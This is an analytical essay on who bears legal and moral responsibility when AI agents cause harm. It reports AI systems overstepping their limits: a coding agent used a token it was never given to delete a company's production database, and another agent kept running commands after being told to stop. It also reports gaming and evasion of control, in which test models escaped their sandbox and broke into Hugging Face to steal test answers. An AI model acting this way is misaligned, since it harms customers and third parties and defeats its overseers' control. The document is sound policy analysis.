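In the next case, nobody asked for anything wrong or implied that they wanted it. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a tool that writes and runs code, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

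The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine job in "staging", a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. To do that it needed a token, a long password that lets a program give Railway commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he writes that they had no idea it could also delete data. With one command, the agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held both the production database and the backups Railway had made of it.

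The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people turned up at rental counters to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The data still existed in the offsite copies that Railway keeps in case of disasters. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane had everything back on Sunday, and that the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. The harm was therefore a weekend without records, though an intact copy was available throughout. Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later nobody at Railway could tell him whether recovery was possible. A better emergency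 procedure might have prevented most of the harm even after the deletion.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied, "I guessed instead of verifying", and listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. It is better evidence that the agent had been given rules, although the one it quoted at length forbade destructive commands in *git*, which manages versions of code, not storage volumes. Crane points out that such rules are only advice to the model.

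### What each party could have done

At least four parties could have prevented the loss.

- Anthropic, which developed the model, could have trained it to stop and ask when a credential fails, and not to use credentials that nobody gave it for the job.
- Cursor, the toolmaker, could have made its software hold every deletion until a person approved it.
- Railway could have delayed the deletion, kept the customer's backups outside the volume and made it clear what each token could do.
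- PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent copy of its data with another company.

Railway had the least excuse for its part. In the company's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab admits that customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the deletion was immediate when a program sent the same command. Railway had evidently seen the danger and protected only some of its customers from it. It extended the delay to programs within days, so the precaution can't have been very hard to add.

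The dispute about the token is more even. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create narrower ones, limited to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. But these limits restrict where a token works, not which commands it allows. A token for managing the live site's addresses might still have allowed someone to delete the live site's data. If so, a more careful customer could have chosen the narrower token and still lost the database.

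Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. He also lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which, he says, an agent kept running commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Cursor is therefore in a similar position to the owner of an ox that has gored before. In Cursor's favour, the agent sent an ordinary web request, which is harder for software to recognise as destructive than a plain command to delete files, but the request did contain the word "volumeDelete".

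Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many people online blamed Crane. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. That is a little unfair if Crane's account is right, since he gave the agent a job in staging and it got into production by itself. But the token was kept where an agent was working, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

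Crane also had some warning about agents in general. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had described how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost years of course data when a small setup mistake led Anthropic's coding agent to treat his live website as safe to delete. Grigorev got the data back and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He blamed himself, while Crane blamed his suppliers, and both explanations largely overlook the other parties' mistakes.

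### Can anyone say that the machine acted alone?

Crane wrote that the agent chose deletion "entirely on its own initiative", and Cooper called it a "rogue customer AI". Their descriptions suggest a defence that any of the four parties might try, though neither man was defending a lawsuit. If the machine made the decision, perhaps none of the parties is responsible for it.

Air Canada tried something similar. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and the chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's employees later told him this wasn't allowed. He claimed the difference in fare in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

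Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and said it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The argument should have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work, so Air Canada was asking for more protection than it would have had if an employee had given the answer. The tribunal found the airline negligent, held that Moffatt didn't have to double-check the chatbot's answer, and awarded him C$812.02 in total.

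The decision doesn't bind other courts, and according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. If the chatbot was repeating a script that someone at Air Canada had written, the case was really about an inaccurate web page.

Google's AI summaries compose their own text. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw a summary that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring people into subscription traps. The AI had confused the publisher with other firms. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop spreading most of these claims.

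Google argued that it was only displaying what other people had published. The judges answered that the summary used its own words and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. They treated it as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. They were also not persuaded by the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. They reasoned that having to check every link "would significantly diminish the very utility of the feature" (translation by PPC Land).

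The judges also reasoned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to take to court, since the owners of the linked pages hadn't said anything false about it. This reasoning, which can sound like choosing a culprit because somebody wants one, is sounder here because the publisher wanted an order to stop, not damages. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, and it makes sense to direct one at whoever can comply. The judges were enforcing a duty to prevent a recurrence and didn't need to decide whether Google was to blame.

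Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, says the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not. The judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and it expressed nobody's convictions. They therefore treated the summary as Google's statement but not its opinion. These positions are consistent, since a newspaper can be liable for a misprint that nobody on its staff believes.

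Google has said it will appeal the Munich judgment, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a different dispute, described in SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). A trademark owner had sued because the AI summaries directed people to cheap imitations of its branded perfumes. The text stayed close to the ordinary search results, so the judges treated it as a way of finding information and not as Google's own advertising. Both courts asked whose statement a sensible reader would take the text to be, and the AI's independence didn't help Google in either case.

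California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls her bill, AB 316, "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

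It may be less powerful than she hopes, because defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. A toolmaker in Cursor's position couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it could say that nobody would have expected the agent to search unrelated files for a token. The two defenses are similar, but the second is a real excuse if true, and the toolmaker would need evidence for it. Earlier deletions by other agents would count against the second defense.

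The section would also stop PocketOS from telling its rental firms that the agent acted alone, because PocketOS used the agent. It doesn't obviously cover Railway, which neither built nor used the agent. Railway would hardly need to claim that the agent acted alone, though, since it could argue that a customer's program sent it a valid command. That argument concerns the customer's fault, and AB 316 lets defendants introduce evidence of other people's fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

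Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wants the government to enforce existing laws when conduct "involves AI no differently than when it does not", according to Inside Privacy. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reports that he told lawmakers the same thing nine days before the PocketOS deletion and promised to act against deceptive claims about AI. Under this approach, a company would get neither extra protection nor extra duties because a machine acted independently. The FTC's existing powers would be more useful against a vendor that advertised guardrails it didn't have than for deciding who owes what after a deletion.

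### Three necessary failures

If nobody can shift their share of the responsibility onto the machine, the people and companies involved have to divide it among themselves. Computer scientists and mathematicians have proposed several ways of measuring responsibility that could help them do so.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss had three causes. The toolmaker let the agent delete things without approval, the cloud provider carried out the deletion at once, and the customer left a powerful token where the agent could find it. If any one of the three had acted differently, the data would have been safe.

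Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each of the eleven voters' degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1.

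The three parties to the deletion are like the six voters in the close election. Each one's choice was decisive without any other change, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they don't show how to divide a bill, but blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If three people each hold a key to a safe and all give their keys to a thief, each can be fully to blame for the theft. The scores also resemble the legal rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim may collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer and leave that wrongdoer to pursue the others.

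The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a group gains by cooperating, always produces shares that add up to the whole. If the three failures occurred one after another, the loss would happen only once the last was in place, so the party behind the last one bears the whole loss in that order. Each party comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each party's share is 1/3.

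Both measures give the three parties equal scores because both depend only on which combinations of failures would have caused the loss. A company that ignored ten warnings gets the same score as one that made an understandable slip.

The Shapley value also has a less obvious problem. Suppose a contractor had left a second token, just as powerful, in the same folder. The agent could have used either, so the loss now requires the toolmaker's failure, the cloud provider's failure and at least one of the two tokens. There are 24 orders for four parties, and the customer's failure completes the set in only two of them. The shares become:

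- toolmaker, 10/24, or about 42 per cent
- cloud provider, 10/24, or about 42 per cent
- customer, 2/24, or about 8 per cent
- contractor, 2/24, or about 8 per cent

The customer's share has fallen from 33 per cent to 8 because somebody else made the same mistake. The two careless people together bear only half the share that the customer bore alone. This is a numerical version of the excuse Thompson rejected, that if I hadn't done it someone else would have. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a milder form of the same problem, since it reduces the customer's score from 1 to 1/2.

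The shares also depend on how one counts the parties. The earlier calculation left out Anthropic. If the model's bad judgment was a fourth necessary failure, each party's Shapley share is 1/4. The customer's share falls from 33 per cent to 25, even though its conduct is unchanged, and the model and the tool together now account for half. Similarly, people in the bank-hacking experiment blamed a user less after reading that the AI system had two parts.

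### How much difference each choice made

Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure that takes account of what people know, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). It measures how much a different choice would have reduced the chance of the harm, as things looked when the party chose, and then applies a discount if the better choice would have cost more. The formula is

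(p − q) × (N − c)/N

where p is the chance of harm given what the party did, q is the chance if it had chosen differently, c is the extra cost of choosing differently, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A small N makes cost a better excuse. If several better choices were available, the party's score is the highest that any of them gives.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the customer had a 2 per cent chance of losing its data this way over a year (p = 0.020), and that no precaution would have cost anything extra.

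- A 48-hour delay at the cloud provider would have cut the chance to 0.001, a reduction of 0.019.
- An approval step in the coding tool would have cut it to 0.004, a reduction of 0.016, because people sometimes approve things without reading them.
- Storing the token elsewhere would have cut it to 0.010, a reduction of 0.010, because the agent might have found another way in.

These three reductions are the scores. Each party's share is its score divided by the total, 0.045. The cloud provider gets 42 per cent, the toolmaker 36 and the customer 22.

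That division is not part of the definition of blameworthiness, which gives no reason for it. The reductions add up to more than twice the risk there was to remove, because the precautions would have prevented many of the same accidents. Dividing by the total also makes each party's share depend on the others' circumstances. Suppose the approval step would have annoyed users enough to have a cost of 25, with N at 100. The toolmaker's score falls from 0.016 to 0.012, and its share from 36 per cent to 29. The customer's share rises from 22 per cent to 24, although nothing about its own choice has changed.

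Even so, these shares seem closer to what the parties deserve than an equal three-way split. Most of the blame falls where an easy precaution would have done the most good, which is also why Railway's lack of a delay seems so blameworthy.

The hardest part is deciding whose estimate of the risk to use. Crane writes that his company would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. By his estimate at the time, moving it would have barely reduced the risk. If that lowers the customer's score to 0.001, its share falls to about 3 per cent. That might be fair to Crane, since Railway admits that it didn't make the token's power obvious, but as a general rule it would reward people for not finding out about risks. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing about its side effects. The degree of blame is zero relative to what the doctor believed,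 but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known.

It is therefore better to use the estimate that a reasonable person in that position would have made, which changes as accidents accumulate. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone who has read several such stories and still leaves a powerful token where an agent can find it should get a higher score than Crane, even if the token and the agent are the same.

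The measure also doesn't account for whose job it was to prevent the harm. Each rental firm could have printed its Saturday bookings on a few sheets of paper on Friday night. If printing would have cut the chance of a chaotic morning by 0.019, a firm that knew software sometimes fails would get as high a score as the cloud provider. But the firms were paying PocketOS to keep their records so that they wouldn't need to do this. Asking how much difference people could have made is useful only once their duties are clear.

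### Juries and contracts

Under comparative fault, jurors divide the damages by percentage without a formula. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* tells them to consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew and how strongly the conduct was connected with the harm. They can therefore take account of duties, warnings and excuses, which the Shapley value leaves out. In the *Benavides* case, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla.

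But nobody can check the jury's answer. Another jury could hear the same evidence about the 48-hour delay and assign the cloud provider 60 per cent of the fault, or 25, and neither jury would have to explain why.

A jury might never hear a case like this one, because American courts often reject negligence claims between businesses when the loss is purely financial and a contract covers the matter. The contract then determines who pays. Software companies' standard terms commonly exclude lost profits and cap the company's liability at the fees the customer has recently paid.

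Suppose the rental firms lost $90,000 in all and PocketOS compensated them. The customer pays the cloud provider $100 a month and the toolmaker $40, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. These figures are invented too. The methods would divide the loss like this:

| Method | Cloud provider | Toolmaker | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, treated as joint and several liability | up to $90,000 | up to $90,000 | up to $90,000 |
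| Shapley value | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Blameworthiness scores turned into shares | $38,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 |
| Contracts with capped liability | $1,200 | $480 | $88,320 |

The contracts leave 98 per cent of the loss with the customer, although the customer had the lowest blameworthiness score. This isn't necessarily unjust. A cloud provider that had to insure every customer's business would charge far more than $100 a month. The customer also knows better than anyone what its data is worth, and can pay for another backup. If both sides understood the terms, the liability cap is part of what they agreed to.

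This argument is less convincing when the supplier wrote the terms and the customer clicked to accept them. It doesn't apply to people who weren't part of the deal, such as the rental firms, which never agreed to Railway's or Cursor's terms. If PocketOS's own contracts cap its liability, or if it can't afford to pay, the rental firms bear the loss, even though they had the least to do with causing it.

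A cap of $1,200 also gives the cloud provider little financial reason to add a delay. Railway added one within days anyway, but by then Crane's post, which eventually drew more than 6.8 million views, was already spreading. A customer without that publicity would have had to rely on the contract.

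## The AI break-in at Hugging Face: harm that nobody ordered

PocketOS had chosen to use the agent that deleted its data. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, had no part in running the AI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* explains that the agents were OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

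OpenAI developed the models, deployed them and, as the user, set their task. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop the models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. That is a sensible way to run such a test, since it would reveal little about how dangerous a model could be if the model refused the task. But it left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone else.

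In July the company said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. In August it called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These descriptions can both be true, because the models pursued a good score, while OpenAI wanted to know how well they could hack, and stolen answers are useless for that.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the break-in peaked from 11 to 13 July, and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

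*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping from the test environment in late May, before the break-in, and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

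It also imposed stricter controls on its research systems, even though they would slow its work, and said it would strengthen protections during tests. It shut down the unreleased model that had done most of the damage and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings.

### A break-in without a burglar

A person who did this would have been easy to prosecute under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. Its basic offence is *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Act also covers people who damage a computer recklessly, or even without recklessness, but only if they accessed it intentionally. A prosecutor therefore has to find somebody who meant to break in.

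It is difficult to find a guilty intention here, because OpenAI's engineers meant the models to attack a target they had every right to attack. They were like archers practising in their own garden when an arrow goes over the fence. Criminal courts will convict a man who shoots at one person and hits another, because he already had a guilty intention, but someone shooting at a straw target has none. The innocent-agent rule could make Catherine Michael guilty, even though her poison reached her son by a route she hadn't planned, because she wanted him dead. The rule can't be used in the same way against the engineers, because it doesn't create an intention where nobody had one.

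What OpenAI knew in May doesn't show intent either. A court may treat someone who is practically certain of a result as intending it, but seeing models leave a test environment doesn't make someone practically certain that they will break into another company. It is better evidence of carelessness, or possibly of recklessness. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after the company learned the source, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent".

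Other crimes have the same problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* describes a hypothetical hospital that has an AI agent code its bills and send them to the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent works out that the hospital will fail without more money, and starts using codes that inflate the bills. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". The hospital's managers have a better excuse than the participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit" in the die game, because there are honest ways to increase receipts and they told the agent to obey the law. They would lose that excuse if they noticed a suspicious jump in income and didn't look into it.

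Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He is probably right about hacking crimes. A victim may still have a civil claim for negligence, but the victim would have to prove that the company was careless, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

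Removing the word "intentionally" from hacking law for everyone would be a mistake, because it would criminalise people who access a computer without authorisation by accident, such as by clicking a link to a page that should have been private. If legislators want the law to cover companies like OpenAI, they need a separate rule for people who release something that can break into computers by itself.

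### New rules or old ones?

A Senate subcommittee discussed the problem on 30 September 2026, in a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI agents are products and that their makers should answer for the damage they do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that he was pushing for strict developer liability. But in the remarks quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he asked for liability based on fault, for companies that "make that product in a reckless kind of way".

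Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that ordinary civil law could address much of the problem, because judges have been adapting it to new situations for centuries. He thought criminal law had a role too, but said its requirement of intent was written with humans in mind. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he also suggested that Congress let victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack, and hold developers and deployers strictly liable if such an attack kills or seriously injures someone. The law already lets victims sue hackers, but only for a violation of the Act, so the same requirement of intent applies.

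Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The Democrats mostly wanted compulsory safety standards. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. AI executives had signed one at the White House the day before, and President Trump had called it "morally binding".

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, argue that existing liability law will do more for safety. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if creators "are liable for what they build and generate".

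There is a good argument for this position. A regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, whereas a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent them. The company also usually knows its systems better than any official does. But the argument works only if the company expects to pay, which is doubtful under existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that some legal experts think the hacking and product liability laws might be too weak, and that there are few precedents on how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

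Taken literally, Bessent's sentence also goes further than existing law. It would make creators liable for whatever their systems do, while a negligence claim succeeds only if the creator was careless. If he meant what he said, he should support a new law.

The administration still trusts the courts, but it has also begun to threaten developers. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents at once and "remedy any and all harm". This followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force warned of consequences but didn't specify any. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, but its prosecutors can't do much because the hacking law requires intent, which nobody had in this case.

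### Who would pay, and on what condition

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the hacking law to make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable. In the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 葉 (2026) writes that operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

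Six days later, Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc describes it as making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Hawley had already proposed another bill, with the Democrat Dick Durbin, that would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims when the systems cause harm (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

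None of these proposals was law by mid-October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

| Proposal | Who is liable | On what condition | Would it cover a similar break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy | Operator | Knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Hard to prove |
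| Hawley and Murphy | Developer | Lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known the agent could hack | Yes, if the isolation or monitoring was inadequate |
| Trahan's draft | Developer | None about care | Probably |
| Ohm | Developer and deployer | None about care, but only for death or serious injury | No, since nobody was hurt |

The condition for developers in the Hawley-Murphy bill fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be about the safeguards. Turning off the filters for the test was reasonable if the isolation was good and somebody was watching. It is hard to see how it could be reasonable to carry on without fixing the problem after models had got out in late May.

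The condition for operators is less clear. Roll Call reports that Hawley wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment, which wouldn't require them to be certain that damage would happen. If the bill does require them to know this, it will rarely apply to anyone except people who want the damage, and existing law already covers them.

The developer's condition raises a different worry, because "should have known" requires only negligence, and prison is a severe penalty for negligence. Slabe's proposed offence also depends on whether the developer took reasonable precautions, but it applies only to companies. The Hawley-Murphy standard would be easier to defend if negligence led only to liability for damages, and prison were reserved for executives who knew of the danger and ignored it.

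### Keeping it in at one's peril

Trahan's approach is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if one took reasonable care. English judges gave its best-known justification in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired competent engineers to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine nearby. The judges made Rylands pay even though he hadn't been careless himself.

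Justice Blackburn said that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". The neighbour had no say in taking the risk and gained nothing from it, so the person who collected the water for his own purposes should bear the loss. The House of Lords approved Blackburn's reasoning, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

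The break-in closely resembles Fletcher's case. OpenAI gathered something dangerous for its own purposes and tried to keep it in, but it escaped and did harm elsewhere. Like Fletcher, Hugging Face had no say in the risk. But English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Read v J Lyons* (1947) a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the premises. *Cambridge Water* (1994) requires the type of damage to be foreseeable, and *Transco* (2003) confines the rule to extraordinary uses of land that damage somebody else's land. A company whose servers were broken into would therefore probably lose in an English court, even though Blackburn's reasoning suits its case well.

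American courts turned the idea into a broader rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and if it isn't in common use. Driving is too common to qualify, which is one reason a careful driver doesn't pay damages for an accident. A shop's chatbot would meet neither condition. Only a handful of companies test the hacking skills of the most capable models, so that activity has a much better chance of qualifying. But the rule covers physical harm to people and property, and a company that has to rebuild its servers and investigate an intrusion has mostly lost money and time.

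Weil made the fullest case for applying this rule to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks negligence law is too narrow because a victim has to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken, such as a particular test. But if nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on everyone else. Courts in negligence cases seldom examine the more important decision, which is whether to build or run the system at all.

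Economists point out that a company that has to pay only for accidents caused by its carelessness has no financial reason to run 50 risky tests a year instead of 500, as long as it runs each one carefully. If it has to pay for every accident, it will run only the tests that seem worth the risk.

Weil also worries about disasters so large that no company could pay for them. A company that can lose only what it owns has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its value or a thousand times. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run of some test has:

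- a 1 in 100 chance of a break-in that costs others $10 million, or $100,000 per run on average
- a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion, or $1 million per run on average

If the company could pay for the break-ins but not for the disaster, ordinary damages would make it take account of only $100,000 of the risk. To make it take account of the remaining $1 million, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for each break-in, because 1 per cent of $100 million is $1 million. Each break-in would then cost the company $110 million.

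This would give the company the right incentive, but it is hard to do. Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 100,000 for an event that has never happened, and if the true figure is 1 in a million, the addition should be $10 million. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for conduct worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, so Weil's proposal would probably need legislation. Strict liability for the harm that happened has neither of these problems.

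### What strict liability might cost

Opponents of strict liability say it will slow useful work. A developer that pays for all the harm its products cause but collects only part of the value they create may drop projects that are good for society overall. If an AI system helps a chemist find a new drug, for example, most of the benefit goes to patients. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everything AI systems do. It is weaker for activities that are unusually dangerous to outsiders, since a blasting company also creates benefits it can't charge for and still pays when its rocks hit a house.

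Safety testing is a special case because its main purpose is to find dangers before the public faces them. If every accident during a test is expensive, a developer may test less and so find fewer dangers. But it could also isolate its tests better, and it would still have to pay for the accidents that an untested product causes after release. So strict liability shouldn't discourage testing much if it applies equally to accidents after release, but it would be a mistake to apply it only to tests.

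Insurance is a harder problem because insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are few records of break-ins by AI agents. Insurers also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and a single fault could produce claims from all of them in one week. If no insurer will sell cover, strict liability may bankrupt smaller developers and leave only the largest, which can pay from their own funds.

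The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their liability. That made the industry possible, but a cap leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the worst accidents. Those are the accidents Weil most wants developers to think about.

Strict liability could also make users careless. If the developer pays whenever an agent does damage, a customer has less reason to keep a powerful token out of the agent's reach. Courts can partly address this by reducing a careless victim's damages, which the *Restatement (Third)* allows in strict liability cases. They also need a way to make users pay when their carelessness harms somebody else. Because Trahan's draft puts the burden on developers, it matters a great deal whether a developer that has paid a victim can recover a share from a reckless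 customer.

This last objection hardly applies to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was its own user and no customer could have become careless in the belief that OpenAI would pay. Legislators could therefore start with strict liability for harm that a developer's systems cause while the developer itself is running them. The rule would be narrow, but it would cover the cases in which the public knows least about the risk and the developer has the most control.

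### The European directives

The European Union already makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of negligence, and Directive 2024/2853 extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws. The 1985 directive it replaces did not make clear whether software counted as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

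The liability is less strict than in *Rylands*. The victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product might foreseeably be misused and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. So the manufacturer can't defend itself by proving that its engineers were careful, but it can argue that the product was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

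Several rules help the victim. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Software suppliers usually use contracts to limit what they owe, but the manufacturer can't do so here. But it can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it supplied the product, though member states may remove this defence.

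That defence could matter a lot for AI agents, because developers often discover what their agents can do only after release. But the directive doesn't excuse a manufacturer just because a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled or from its failure to supply a necessary security update. A developer that learns its agent behaves dangerously therefore risks liability if it doesn't fix the problem.

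Even so, Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive. Only individual people can, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property and data that people use only for their work. Nor does it cover a prototype that a company runs only in its own laboratory, because the prototype isn't on the market. Constantin notes that Europe's existing AI rules may not cover OpenAI's internal model either. A product law protects people only once a system is on the market, and the most dangerous systems may do their harm before then.

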